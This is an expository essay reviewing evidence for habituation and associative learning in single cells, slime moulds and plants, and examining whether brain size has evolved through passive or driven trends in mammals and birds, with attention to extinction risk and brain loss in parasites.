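The single-celled *Stentor coeruleus* contracts into a ball when someone taps its dish, and stops contracting if the taps continue. Ignoring harmless taps is useful because a contracted cell cannot feed. But stopping does not by itself show habituation, because a cell that had run out of energy would also stop contracting.

Rajan, Makushok and colleagues found that cells which had stopped responding to a tap still contracted when tapped harder, so they were not exhausted. The population's response declined gradually because individual cells switched abruptly, at different times, from a high chance of contracting to a low one.

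*A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus* reports experiments in which cells received 60 taps, a break and another 60 taps. The taps came every one, two or three minutes, and the break lasted one, two, three or five hours. Each of the 12 combinations was tested on 100 cells, giving 144,000 recorded responses. After the break, the cells responded nearly as often as they had at the start, but they habituated faster the second time, which suggests that they retained some effect of the first taps.

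This is hard to explain with a single fading memory. Suppose the chance of contracting depends only on the amount of one substance inside the cell. If a cell contracts half the time at some point in each series, it must contain the same amount of the substance at both points, and the next tap should have the same effect. The tap had a larger effect in the second series, so the cell probably has at least one other, slower memory, which changes how fast it learns.

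Researchers have also begun to look for the molecules involved. UCSF's *No Brain Required* (2026) reports that *Stentor* habituates with molecular machinery like that in human neurons. But the resemblance is incomplete, because in *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (2026), two drugs that block protein production made cells habituate faster, the opposite of their effect in animals.

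### A minimal circuit for habituation

One way to judge how strongly habituation indicates intelligence is to find out how simple a mechanism can produce it. Pla-Mauri and Solé designed genetic circuits for bacteria and simulated them on a computer. In their habituation circuit, a signal molecule enters the cell and binds to a receptor protein, and together they switch on two genes. One makes a fluorescent protein, which serves as the visible response. The other makes a repressor protein that blocks production of the fluorescent one.

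The circuit works because the two proteins last for different lengths of time. The fluorescent protein breaks down quickly, so each pulse of signal produces a separate flash. In the simulation, the repressor breaks down a hundred times more slowly, so some of it remains when the next pulse arrives. Its amount I changes according to

dI/dt = α × (signal response) − γI

where α is the maximum rate of production and γ is the rate of loss. If I is measured in suitable units, the repressor reduces production of the fluorescent protein to a fraction 1/(1 + I²) of its full rate.

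If each pulse adds 0.5 units of repressor and a tenth of the total disappears before the next pulse, the first five responses are 100%, 83%, 58%, 40% and 29% of full strength, counting only the repressor left over from earlier pulses. If the pulses are far enough apart for nine tenths of the repressor to disappear between them, the response stays above 99% however many pulses there are. The circuit therefore habituates to frequent stimuli but hardly at all to rare ones, as animals do.

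Making more repressor strengthens habituation but also lowers the peak response. A cell that habituates strongly in this way responds less to every stimulus that uses the same pathway. Gene circuits are also much slower than neurons, because cells need time to make and remove proteins. *Stentor* can contract almost instantly, so it must use faster machinery for the contraction itself, even if slow changes in protein levels adjust it.

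Pla-Mauri and Solé also designed a circuit for sensitisation, in which repeated stimulation strengthens the response. It reuses most of the habituation circuit, but the repressor blocks a protein that would otherwise limit the number of receptors. Small rearrangements of common parts can produce simple learning, so it may be fairly easy to evolve. Habituation alone is weak evidence of intelligence, though the faster relearning in *Stentor* seems to need more than the minimal habituation circuit.

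### Associative learning in single cells

Associative learning is harder to demonstrate than habituation, because the experimenter must show that the organism responds to the relation between two events. The psychologist Beatrice Gelber tried to demonstrate it in the 1950s and 1960s with *Paramecium aurelia*, a single-celled organism that swims with cilia and eats bacteria.

Gelber dipped a bare wire into the water and the cells ignored it, but a wire coated with bacteria attracted them. After several sessions with the coated wire, the cells gathered around a bare wire too. The Scientist's *Investigating Whether Single Cells Learn* describes two control groups, one trained with a bare wire and one with no wire or food, neither of which showed the effect.

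Critics replied that the coated wire might have left bacteria in the water, which would have kept the cells nearby. The two controls do not rule this out, because neither group received bacteria during training. Gelber responded with further experiments, but most biologists still believed that single cells could not learn associations.

In *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* (2021), Gershman, Balbi and colleagues argue that Gelber's findings deserve another look and that the old criticisms can be reinterpreted. In The Scientist's *Can Single Cells Learn*, Gershman cites as part of the case evidence that some memories in multicellular organisms are stored inside cells, for example as chemical changes to DNA. If neurons can store memories without changing their connections, a *Paramecium*'s lack of such connections does not rule out learning.

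The theoretical obstacle to learning without a nervous system is weak. *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* notes that chemical reactions can in principle carry out any computation, including those of a neural network. It also discusses an experiment in which *Paramecium caudatum* seemed to learn that a vibration predicts an electric shock, but cautions that the shocks might simply have made the cells more likely to avoid any disturbance. That would be sensitisation, which does not require the cells to link the vibration with the shock.

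In 2026 a Harvard group reported a new experiment with *Stentor*, listed in Gershman Lab's *Working papers* as "Associative learning in the protozoan Stentor coeruleus", by Doan, Theroux, Ramdas and Gershman. The fullest account of the design is in Naked Science's *Одноклеточный организм проявил способность к сложному обучению*. The experimenters first gave dishes of several dozen cells 60 strong taps, one every 45 seconds, which is about how long a cell takes to stretch out after contracting. The cells habituated. The experimenters then gave pairs of taps at the same interval, each a weak tap followed one second later by a strong one.

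The researchers counted how many cells contracted after the weak tap but before the strong one. The number rose during the early pairs and later fell. Weak taps alone produced no such rise. Gershman told Refractor that the result "suggests that individual cells can implement non-trivial learning algorithms."

The control shows that repeating a weak tap is not enough to cause the rise. It does not by itself exclude sensitisation, a general increase in responsiveness after strong taps, because the control cells received no strong taps. A stricter control would give the same numbers of weak and strong taps at unrelated times. Naked Science reports that in the timing tests, the effect was weaker when the gap between the two taps was longer. Sensitisation should depend mostly on how recently the last strong tap came, and lengthening the gap within a pair changes that very little. Association is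 therefore the better explanation, though the experiment is less clear-cut than Pavlov's, because a weak tap and a strong tap probably act on many of the same receptors, while Pavlov's sound and food were entirely different kinds of event.

The response later fell because the cells were habituating to strong taps while learning that a weak tap predicts one, so they had less and less reason to respond to the weak tap.

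Amoebas have passed a conditioning test that combined two kinds of stimulus, an electric field and a peptide (a short chain of amino acids). *Amoeba proteus* normally crawls towards the negative electrode in an electric field, and certain peptides attract it. Experimenters applied the field with a peptide at the positive electrode, so that the two stimuli pulled in opposite directions. Afterwards, conditioned amoebas moved towards the positive electrode even without the peptide. According to *Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae*, this behaviour lasted 44 minutes on average, and a related species behaved similarly. *Cell Motility and Cancer* reports that experimenters tracked more than 700 cells under various conditions. The sample is large, but crawling cells tend to keep their direction for a while, so the strength of the result depends on how well the controls rule out this persistence.

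Animals with brains can fail such experiments. Gershman Lab also lists "Failure to classically condition planarian flatworms", by Kelso, Snyder and Gershman, which concerns animals that have brains. A failed test may mean that the animal cannot learn or that the experimenter chose the wrong stimuli, so it is too early to rank *Stentor* above a flatworm.

### *Physarum* and its tubes

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* has shown a wider range of abilities than any of these cells. In its feeding stage it is a single cell with millions of nuclei. It can cover 900 square centimetres and crawl at up to 5 centimetres per hour. Its fan-shaped front explores, and a network of tubes extends behind it. The fluid in the tubes reverses direction every few minutes.

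Reid (2023), in *Thoughts from the forest floor*, explains how the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* finds its way without central control. Every part of the cell contracts rhythmically. Food makes nearby parts soften and contract faster, so fluid flows towards them, while light and some salts stiffen the parts exposed to them. Neighbouring parts synchronise their contractions, so waves of contraction spread out from the food. Tubes that lie along the direction of the waves carry more fluid and thicken, while tubes that lie across it carry less and decay.

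The shortest route ends up with most of the flow because tubes thicken as they carry more, and thicker tubes can carry more. Suppose two tubes of equal width connect the same two pieces of food, one 3 centimetres long and the other 4. The pressure difference is the same for both, but the shorter tube offers less resistance, so it carries 57% of the flow. If each tube's capacity then becomes proportional to the flow it has just carried, the ratio between the two flows grows by a factor of 4/3 in each round. After ten rounds the shorter tube carries 96% of the flow, without any part of the cell measuring either route.

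In 2000 Nakagaki and colleagues spread a slime mould through a small maze with food at two exits. It withdrew from the dead ends and the longer routes until one tube remained along the shortest path. Where two routes were almost equally long, it chose each about equally often. Reid points out that researchers have never made an individual solve the same maze twice, so these experiments test navigation rather than learning. In some other mazes, the smell of food spreads along the corridors and the slime mould only has to follow it.

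Tero and colleagues (2010) set a slime mould the harder problem of connecting food placed at points representing 36 places around Tokyo, which took it about 26 hours. A good transport network has to balance direct routes against a short total length and a low risk that one broken link cuts places off. Over 21 trials, the slime mould's networks averaged about the same total length as the real railway, and their routes were about as direct. The railway was less vulnerable to breakages, since losing a single link would cut off part of it in about 4% of cases, compared with 14% or more for the slime mould's networks.

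The slime mould experiment shows that a simple local rule can solve a problem that people find hard. A lineage may therefore get much of the benefit of planning without evolving the ability to plan. The result doesn't show that a slime mould is almost as clever as Tokyo's railway engineers, because the engineers also had to deal with money, land and existing lines, and a computer model with a flow rule much like the one above makes similar networks.

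### Memory outside the cell and habituation inside it

*Physarum* leaves a trail of slime wherever it crawls and usually avoids its own trails. Reid and colleagues tested in 2012 whether the trail works as a memory. They put slime moulds in a dish with a U-shaped barrier between them and some sugar. An organism that only follows the smell gets stuck inside the U. On clean jelly, 96% reached the sugar, but only 33% did when the experimenters had already covered the jelly with slime, so that a fresh trail did not stand out.

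The slime mould's memory is the slime it leaves in the dish, outside its body, but it still uses this memory flexibly. It will cross its own slime if the food ahead is concentrated enough. Reid also describes experiments in which slime moulds avoided places explored by starving members of the same clone, but moved towards places explored by well-fed ones. When offered several foods of different compositions, a slime mould spreads over a combination that gives it a suitable ratio of protein to carbohydrate.

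Boisseau, Vogel and Dussutour reported habituation in *Physarum* in 2016. To reach food, slime moulds had to cross a bridge containing quinine or caffeine, which they normally avoid but which were harmless at the concentrations used. At first they hesitated and crossed in a thin strand. After several days of repeated crossings, they crossed much as they would a plain bridge. Slime moulds habituated to quinine still avoided caffeine, and vice versa, so they had not become generally less sensitive. After two days without the substance, the aversion returned.

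In *Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network in plasmodium*, Yoneoka and Takamatsu (2023) used a similar design with quinine. They ran eight sets of experiments with 30 set-ups each, about half of them with plain bridges as controls. The table gives the crossing times of one typical slime mould from each group.

| Day | Plain bridge (minutes) | Quinine bridge (minutes) |
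|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 110 | 285 |
| 2 | 80 | 280 |
| 3 | 120 | 210 |
| 4 | 110 | 150 |

The plain-bridge times show that the improvement did not come only from practice at crossing bridges. On the fifth day, the researchers cut the tube networks of some trained slime moulds, let the wounds heal and tested the moulds again. The cutting reduced their habituation, which suggests that part of the memory was in the shape of the network.

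The quinine itself may also be part of the explanation. Earlier experiments had found that slime moulds absorb quinine during training and retain it, and a slime mould that already contains quinine may react less to more of it. That would still be a useful effect of experience, but a very different one from a neuron changing its connections. *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists* (Larson, 2023) discusses experiments in which a habituated slime mould passed its habituation to another by fusing with it. Stored quinine could easily explain this, since the two cells share their fluid.

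Researchers use ten criteria to identify habituation in animals, and Yoneoka and Takamatsu count seven that *Physarum* has met. But they say they do not use the word "habituation" in its original psychological sense. This is sensible, because the mechanism in *Physarum* may have little in common with the one in animals.

### Peas, fans and light

*Learning by Association in Plants* (Gagliano et al., 2016) makes the best-known claim of associative learning in plants. Gagliano and colleagues grew pea seedlings at the base of Y-shaped tubes. For three days, a fan blew from one arm before a light came on, in the same arm for some seedlings and in the opposite arm for others. The seedlings then grew into one arm with only the fan as a cue. About two thirds of the trained seedlings grew into the arm where the fan predicted light, while untrained seedlings grew towards where the light had last been.

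Markel (2020) repeated the procedure with more plants and a scorer who did not know which treatment each plant had received. *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants* reports that the fan had no such effect. Gagliano and colleagues replied that Markel's conditions were unsuitable for testing associative learning. One problem was that Markel's untrained seedlings did not reliably grow towards where the light had last appeared either. If light did not control growth in that set-up, a signal that predicts light might not control it even in a plant able to learn.

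The failed replication removes most of the reason to think peas can learn associations, though it does not prove that they can't. A surprising result from one laboratory needs to be replicated by another, preferably with scoring as careful as Markel's.

Plants adjust to their surroundings. Trewavas (2026), in *Aspects of plant intelligence (ii)*, describes *Polygonum* seedlings that grew far more root in dry soil and far more leaf area in shade. Plants can also keep a chemical trace of past stress that changes how they respond later. Severs and Wang (2025), in *Continual decision‐making dynamics across biological organisms*, mention peas whose root growth is sensitive to risk. Peas with roots in two pots grew more root in the pot with steady nutrients when the average supply was good, and in the variable pot when a steady supply would have been too low. Taking a risk only when the safe option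 meant starvation would look clever in an animal, but a plant could get the same result without comparing the two pots if its roots grew faster wherever they met enough nutrients.

### Whether this is cognition

The best argument for calling these abilities cognition is that they serve the same purposes as cognition in animals with brains. Reid writes that organisms without brains also live in a changing and dangerous world, and benefit from detecting, storing and learning from information. If a rat and a slime mould both remember where they have been and use the memory to escape from a trap, it seems arbitrary to call only one of them cognitive. Brains must also have evolved from something simpler, so we should expect intermediate cases.

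Size and speed may also bias human judgement. *Cellular Autonomy in Evolution* (Money, 2026) quotes Jennings's remark that if an amoeba were as large as a dog, we would credit it with hunger and desire on the same grounds as we do a dog. Trewavas makes a similar point about plants, which look passive mainly because they move slowly. People do overlook behaviour they can't easily see, but they are also quick to see minds in things that have none. Even if a large amoeba seemed to have desires, that would be poor evidence that amoebas have them.

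Trewavas defines intelligence as "adaptively variable behavior during the lifetime of the individual". By this definition, a zebra running from a lion is intelligent, and so is a plant that grows more roots in a drought. Trewavas concludes that all life is intelligent.

This definition is too broad because it covers almost any useful adjustment. If growth counts as behaviour, as it has to for plants, then skin that thickens where a tool rubs against it is also intelligent. Severs and Wang warn that a broad definition of decision-making can include simple reflexes and so explain very little, while a narrow one modelled on human deliberation can make researchers overlook real decisions in unfamiliar organisms. They propose looking for processes that depend on an organism's history and regulate its later behaviour, whether or not the organism has an internal model of the world.

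Sceptics can also point out that these abilities need little machinery. A slowly decaying protein produces habituation, a few enzymes guide *E. coli*, and the shortest path results from flow through tubes. Once we understand these mechanisms, saying that the organisms choose or remember seems to add nothing.

This argument would also apply to animals with brains, because neurons work by simple chemical and electrical steps too. Yet nobody thinks that explaining a memory in a rat's brain shows that the rat did not remember. A better sceptical argument is that these abilities are narrow. A rat that learns to press a lever for food can also learn to press it for water, to avoid a shock or to reach a companion. Nobody has shown that *Stentor* can learn more than a few relations between disturbances, and *E. coli* responds to food in only one way.

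If intelligence is how well a system uses information to solve varied problems, it comes in degrees. *E. coli* has very little. *Stentor* has somewhat more, since its responses depend on its history over hours. *Physarum* has more again, because it can find routes, balance its diet, use trails and stop avoiding a harmless chemical. All three have much less than a rat. Reserving the word "intelligence" for animals would be a decision about vocabulary, which no further experiment on slime moulds could show to be mistaken.

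Researchers have not agreed on standards of evidence either. According to the announcement of a November 2026 workshop in McGivernLab's *Events*, it "remains unresolved" whether tests designed for animals can be applied directly to microorganisms. A tap that shakes a whole *Stentor* is not obviously comparable to a sound that a dog hears, and a tenfold difference in lifespan or speed can change what counts as a long memory.

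### Survival and evolutionary change

What these organisms show about survival depends on how intelligence is defined. If their abilities count as intelligence, every organism described here has some, so none can show that life can do without it. Mayr's microbes then become examples of lineages that had a little intelligence and never acquired much more. Whether intelligence has to increase remains an open question, but their long history suggests that it does not.

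If these abilities do not count as intelligence, the same organisms show that survival does not require intelligence. Trewavas's definition counts any organism that adjusts usefully to its surroundings as intelligent, so it rules out survival without intelligence for such organisms regardless of the experimental evidence. Under any of these definitions, organisms can survive without a nervous system and the large amount of energy that neurons use.

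These experiments do not show whether selection usually favours more intelligence, because they measure only what living organisms do now. A present-day *Stentor* is not an ancestor of animals, and its lineage has been evolving for as long as ours. Its ancestors may have learned better than it does, worse, or about equally well.

For the same reason, learning in *Stentor* does not establish that learning is older than the nervous system. Naked Science includes that suggestion in its report on the 2026 experiment, and UCSF describes learning as possibly a fundamental feature of life. Shared molecules offer some support for an early origin. But cells also use many of these molecules for other purposes, so the ancestors of *Stentor* and of animals could have separately begun using them for learning. To find out which happened, researchers would need to compare many related species and determine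 whether they learn by the same mechanism.

The experiments also did not measure the covariance between a trait and the number of offspring, which is the quantity that matters most in the Price equation. It is plausible that a *Stentor* that ignores harmless taps eats more and divides sooner, but also that it sometimes ignores a predator. The researchers measured contractions and crossing times, but not whether better learners left more descendants or whether differences in learning were heritable.

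Money proposes that single-celled organisms may develop new behaviour first and that mutations may later make it permanent. This is possible because an inherited response can replace a learned one when conditions stay the same for long enough. Money presents the idea as a thought experiment, and testing it would mean following lineages for many generations to see whether the behaviour appeared before the mutation. Even if it did, that would not show a general trend towards greater intelligence, because a mutation that fixes a learned behaviour may leave the cell with less need to learn.

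## The fossil record and comparisons between living species

Fossils and family trees cover longer periods than any experiment on living cells can. The largest brains today are far larger than any that existed 500 million years ago. Biologists disagree about why, because the maximum brain size can rise without any general pressure towards larger brains.

### Spreading away from a floor

In *The Evolution of Life on the Earth* (1994), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that life had to begin about as simple as a living thing can be, next to a limit he called the "left wall". Nothing much simpler could live, so life could spread only towards greater complexity. A few lineages became much more complex, while bacteria, the most common kind of organism, stayed near the limit. Gould accepted that the maximum complexity of organisms had increased over time, but saw this as a side effect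 of life's simple beginning.

A simple model shows how this works. Many lineages start at a floor of zero. At each step, a lineage moves up or down by one with equal chance, except that it stays put if the step would take it below zero. Nothing in the model favours high values.

| Steps taken | Lineages on the floor | Average position | Lineages at ten or higher |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 37.5% | 1.2 | 0% |
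| 16 | 19.6% | 2.7 | 1.3% |
| 64 | 9.9% | 5.9 | 21% |

After 16 steps, the floor is still the most common position, with about 20% of lineages, while about 1.3% are at ten or higher. A lineage at 12 is as likely to go down at its next step as up, but someone who followed only the highest lineages would see a large climb and might expect it to continue.

Intelligence also has a lower limit, since nothing can use less than no information. The model therefore shows that spreading could have raised the maximum, but not that it did. A passive trend can occur even if every lineage is under strong selection, provided that selection favours more intelligence in some places and less in others, and the changes roughly cancel out.

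Gould also noted that life was almost entirely single-celled for the first five sixths of its recorded history. Gould took this delay as strong evidence against progress as the main theme of that history, but conceded that a shortage of oxygen might explain it. Like Mayr's count of lineages, the delay is equally consistent with a trait that is hard to evolve and one that selection seldom favours.

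### Tests for passive and driven trends

In a driven trend, lineages across a group are biased towards higher values. The biologist Daniel McShea developed several ways to tell such a trend from a passive one.

The simplest way to tell whether a trend toward larger brains is passive or driven is to check whether the minimum has risen. Passive spreading raises the average and the maximum but leaves some lineages near the lower limit, so if the minimum rises as well, the trend is probably driven. In mammals, the minimum brain size relative to body size may have risen slightly. *Digitized endocasts and brains* (2025) compares casts of the brain cavity and reports that only a few extinct mammals had smaller brains for their body size than any living mammal. A few specimens are weak evidence either way.

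Comparing ancestors with their descendants is more direct. In a passive trend, increases and decreases should be about equally common, while in a driven trend increases should outnumber decreases. *Evolutionary Trends* explains that the ancestor must be well above the floor for this test to work. In the model above, lineages on the floor go up half the time and never go down, so they would seem to be driven upward. *Driven progressive evolution of genome sequence complexity in Cyanobacteria* (2020) describes McShea's safeguard, which is to use only pairs in which both ancestor and descendant are above the group's average. The paper reports a driven trend in these bacteria, but in the complexity of their DNA sequences, not in anything like intelligence.

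McShea's subclade test is applied to a smaller branch of the family that lies far from the floor. In the model, the descendants of a lineage at ten spread out evenly on both sides of it for the next ten steps. If a real branch instead has a long upper tail like that of the whole group, the same upward bias is probably acting throughout. *Divergent vertebral formulae shape the evolution of axial complexity in mammals* (2023) uses a version that divides the group's lopsidedness into the share that arises within branches and the share that comes from differences between them. A large share within branches suggests a driven trend. The test can't detect a bias that moves every lineage up by the same amount, because this shifts the whole group without making it lopsided.

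Gould cited two early studies, McShea's on the backbones of mammals and George Boyajian's on the shells of ammonites, and neither found a bias towards complexity. *Stepwise shifts underlie evolutionary trends in morphological complexity* (2019), a later study of backbones, however, tested random spreading and a steady upward drive against data that included fossils, and rejected both in favour of a few distinct jumps.

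The average can also rise while every species stays the same. Suppose a group has 100 species with small brains and 100 with large ones, and 30% of the small-brained species die out but only 10% of the large-brained ones. The share of large-brained species then rises from 50% to 56%. *Approaches to Macroevolution* (2017) counts this as an active trend but notes that McShea's definition of a driven trend excludes it. Whether this process matters for brains depends on which species die out.

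### Brain size across 1,504 mammals

In the nineteenth century, two palaeontologists proposed that mammals tend to evolve larger brains relative to their bodies over time, which is now called the Marsh–Lartet rule. Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024) tested it on 1,504 species in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*.

They first had to work out how large a brain to expect in an animal of a given size. For about a century, biologists had assumed a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

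log(brain mass) = log a + b × log(body mass)

Venditti and colleagues found that brain mass rises with body mass in all mammals, but the rise is about 44% weaker in the largest than in the smallest.

The bend in the relationship between brain and body size can change which animals appear to have large brains for their size. Baker, Barton and Venditti (2025), in *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon*, found much the same curve across 4,679 species, from bees to blue whales. A straight line predicts a brain of about 12 kilograms for a sperm whale, while the curve predicts about 7. The actual brain weighs about 7.8 kilograms, which is a third less than the straight line predicts but a tenth more than the curve predicts. Baker and colleagues suggest that some older findings about relative brain size may be artefacts of assuming a straight line.

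Venditti and colleagues used the curve to estimate how fast relative brain size had changed along each branch of the mammal family tree. They then added up the change along the path leading to each species. Species with more total change would have larger brains on average if most of the change was upward, but not if brains had grown and shrunk equally often.

Across all mammals, more change was associated with larger brains. But when the researchers let the relationship differ between orders, they found it only in primates, carnivores and rodents. The remaining mammals showed no trend even when pooled, so the overall relationship came entirely from those three orders.

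The trend was strongest in primates, where it continued for more than 55 million years. Brain mass increased on over 80% of primate branches, while body mass increased on fewer than 65%, so larger bodies do not fully explain the larger brains. Spreading away from a minimum would not produce repeated change in one direction, so the result is good evidence of a driven increase in these groups. It is also good evidence against a general rule, which would have to hold for bats, whales and antelopes as well. A small order might have a weak trend that the data cannot reveal, but a strong tendency shared by all mammals should have shown up when the remaining orders were pooled.

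On the branch leading to humans, relative brain size changed 23 times as fast as the background rate for mammals. This rate measures the amount of change in either direction. It was about 21 times the background rate on the branch leading to Temminck's mouse and about 16 times on the branch leading to living elephants. The human branch stands out because its change was both very fast and upward, and because primate brains had already been growing for tens of millions of years. In bats, relative brain size changed about 2.5 times more slowly than the background rate, perhaps because flight limits how much brain an animal can carry.

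The analysis does not identify what selection favoured in primates. Venditti and colleagues list several candidates, including group living, diet, longer maternal care and using vision to guide the hands. If the main advantage was better control of the hands, problem-solving ability may have increased partly as a by-product.

### Bodies before brains

Researchers use family trees to reconstruct the past from the species at the trees' tips, and fossils are a valuable check on these reconstructions. The Paleocene, the ten million years after an asteroid killed off the large dinosaurs 66 million years ago, used to be an important gap in the fossil evidence. *Brawn before brains in placental mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction* (Bertrand, Shelley and colleagues, 2022) helped to fill it with new CT scans of 34 skulls, half from the Paleocene and half from the Eocene, the epoch that followed.

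After the dinosaurs died out, the relative brain size of mammals fell. Mammals moved into the space the dinosaurs had left and quickly grew larger. Their brains grew too, but by less than expected for the increase in body size. Suppose an animal eight times as heavy as its ancestor should have a brain four times as large. If its brain only triples, its relative brain size drops by a quarter. The Paleocene drop is poor evidence that mammals became less intelligent, but it does show that they could flourish for millions of years without evolving especially large brains for their size.

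During the Eocene, relative brain size rose separately in several groups, including early primates, rodents, carnivores, horses and their relatives, and the group that contains whales and cattle. The growth was greatest in the neocortex, the outer part of the mammalian brain that combines information from the senses, and in a region that helps control eye movements. The parts devoted to smell did not grow in the same way. Many older groups with smaller brains later died out.

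Bertrand and colleagues propose that competition intensified as ecosystems filled up, which made larger brains worthwhile. Predators and prey had similar relative brain sizes in the Paleocene, but predators had larger ones in the Eocene, which is consistent with an arms race. The skulls are not direct evidence of competition, however, and the argument for it rests mainly on timing. The University of Edinburgh's *Mammals put brawn before brains after dinosaurs died out* (2022) reports the team's stronger claim that large brains would probably have harmed the early survivors. That is plausible when food is scarce, but the fossils show only that mammals could survive without large brains relative to their body size.

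The Eocene result also seems to conflict with the finding of a trend in only three orders, since some of the groups whose brains grew were outside those three. Both results could hold if a group's brains grew quickly early on and then sometimes grew and sometimes shrank for tens of millions of years. Brains may have changed in jumps, as the backbones of mammals did.

### Two ways to survive a hard winter

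According to the cognitive buffer hypothesis, large brains help animals cope with changing surroundings by letting them adjust their behaviour. *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds* (2016) reports that birds in more variable environments tend to have larger brains, though the link is weak in some lineages.

Fristoe and Botero (2019), in *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats*, examined the full distribution of relative brain sizes, not just the average, in 1,280 bird species that stay in one region all year. Medium-sized brains were the most common in most of the world. The coldest and least predictable regions had more large-brained and more small-brained species than chance would predict, and almost none in between.

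Grouse have some of the smallest brains for their size of any bird. A grouse can live through a northern winter on buds, twigs and conifer needles, which are easy to find even in deep snow. This food is hard to digest and requires a large gut, which uses a lot of energy. Small-brained birds in these regions also have large bodies, which hold heat and fat. They produce many young, so their numbers recover after a bad winter. Large-brained birds raise fewer young and eat richer food that is harder to find. Many of them store food or switch between ways of feeding.

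Migratory birds that breed in the same regions did not show this split, which suggests that winter is responsible. Among the year-round residents, large brains were more common than small ones, so the cognitive buffer hypothesis is right about many species. But a variable environment does not by itself make a larger brain the best response. A grouse relies on its gut to survive the winter, and a slightly larger brain might harm it if that meant a smaller gut. Few species had medium-sized brains, which suggests that such brains are a disadvantage and gives a reason to doubt that selection can always lead from small brains to larger ones.

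### Brain size and extinction

If species with small brains died out more often, average brain size would rise even without a driven trend. Some studies have linked larger brains to more extinction, and others to less.

Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues (2022), in *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction*, compared 291 living mammal species with 50 that went extinct between about 115,000 and 500 years ago, when the climate changed sharply and humans spread around the world. At the same body size, the living species had brains 83% larger on average. Allowing for differences between orders reduced the gap to 53%, and accounting for the full family tree reduced it to 14%. Most of the raw difference therefore comes from the loss of whole groups of large, small-brained animals, such as giant ground sloths and the armoured relatives of armadillos. Those groups may have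 shared other weaknesses, including long isolation from human hunters.

Even the 14% may be too high. The researchers used a straight line to predict brain size from body mass, but the true relationship is curved, so very heavy animals tend to look small-brained. The extinct species included the heaviest animals in the sample, up to 11 tonnes. Body size also predicted extinction much better than brain size did.

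UT Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores* reports that Eric Abelson found a similar advantage in a study of carnivore extinctions over 40 million years. For most species, including those the size of a weasel, doubling brain size went with considerably lower odds of extinction. For the largest tenth of species, it made little difference.

Among living mammals, by contrast, larger brains relative to body size are linked to a higher risk of extinction. Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues (2016), in *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals*, compared 474 species using the Red List, the standard international ranking of how threatened species are. They used path analysis, which separates a trait's direct effect from effects that pass through other traits. Species with larger brains for their size had longer pregnancies, weaned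 their young later and had smaller litters, and these traits went with greater risk. Brain size had no direct effect on risk across mammals as a whole, though in primates it also raised risk directly.

Slow breeding is dangerous because it delays recovery. A population that has lost half its members returns to its old size in about four years if it grows by 20% a year. At 5% a year it takes about 14 years, and another disaster may strike before then.

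Other studies of living mammals also link larger brains to higher extinction risk. Stanford University's *Brain size might put mammals at extinction risk, Stanford research shows* describes Abelson's earlier finding that species with larger brains relative to their bodies were more often endangered, especially if their bodies were small. *Assessing patterns of extinction risk amongst mammal species in Nigeria* (2026) reports that greater brain mass was associated with higher risk from building, farming, hunting and climate change. Such a link is evidence about brains only to the extent that body size is held constant.

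Abelson attributes the reversal to humans changing what makes a species vulnerable. This can't fully explain it, because human hunting probably caused many of the extinctions that Dembitzer and colleagues studied, and large brains seemed to help species survive then. The kind of threat may matter more. An animal that learns quickly can avoid a new predator or find another water hole, but learning cannot save it from the loss of an entire forest. The earlier extinctions also removed many large mammals with small brains, so these vulnerable species are missing from studies of living ones. And Red List status is a judgement about risk, whereas the fossil studies counted actual extinctions.

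### Losing brains and neurons

Gould (1995), in *The Pattern of Life's History*, argued that much of evolution runs towards less complexity. Parasites are the standard examples. Among the most extreme is *Sacculina*, a barnacle that leaves its brain behind when it enters a crab. *From head to rootlet* (2023) describes a related species whose larva injects a few cells into its host. These cells grow into a system of hollow roots that absorb food inside the host and a sac outside that holds the eggs. The adult has no limbs, mouth or gut.

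The genome of *Sacculina* has not shrunk to match. Martin, Lesny and colleagues (2022), in *Genomic Adaptations to an Endoparasitic Lifestyle in the Morphologically Atypical Crustacean Sacculina*, found about 25,100 protein-coding genes, compared with about 25,600 in an ordinary acorn barnacle. *Sacculina* has lost some genes, but more of its gene families have grown than have shrunk. It sterilises its host crab and makes even males groom the parasite's egg sac as if it were their own brood, so the crab's brain does some of the work that a free-living animal would need its own brain for. According to *Specialized structures on the border* (2020), parasites of this kind form special structures where their roots meet the host's nervous system, which may be where they influence the host's behaviour. The group has probably lived this way for 200 million years.

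Myxozoans are microscopic parasites descended from jellyfish-like animals. According to Nautilus, they have lost many of the genes that other animals use to build nervous systems. Clams and oysters lost their heads as they gave up grazing along the sea floor. Myxozoans, tapeworms, clams and oysters all moved to a way of life with fewer decisions to make.

Koalas seem to fit the same pattern. They have smaller, smoother brains than kangaroos and wallabies, and they live mainly on eucalyptus leaves, which are poisonous and low in nutrients. They sleep for up to 22 hours a day. Researchers usually infer that a poor diet and an undemanding life favoured a brain that uses less energy, but no one has formally tested how well koalas solve problems.

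A brain can also shrink as a side effect of selection for other traits, even in primates, the order with the strongest upward trend of all. *Evolutionary Pathways in Brain Morphology, Development, and Behavior in the Primate Lineage* (Raia and Melchionna, 2026), a review of recent research, describes a study by Aristide of the ancestors of marmosets, tamarins and owl monkeys. The neocortex in this lineage became smaller relative to the rest of the body. Aristide tested 18,177 genes and found signs of positive selection in 12. As a set, these 12 genes had no special connection with the brain, and many were involved in metabolism. Selection for small bodies and rapid breeding may have reduced the neocortex without acting on it directly.

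Domestic animals are another example of reduced brain size, though the best-known figures may be wrong. Researchers in the 1970s and 1980s reported that pigs had lost up to 40% of their brain size since domestication. In *How domestication, feralization and experience-dependent plasticity affect brain size variation* (2024), Cucchi, Neaux and colleagues measured 92 adult skulls and found that brain size was about 18% smaller in mainland pig breeds than in wild boars. The sample was small, and the differences between wild boars and individual mainland breeds were not statistically significant.

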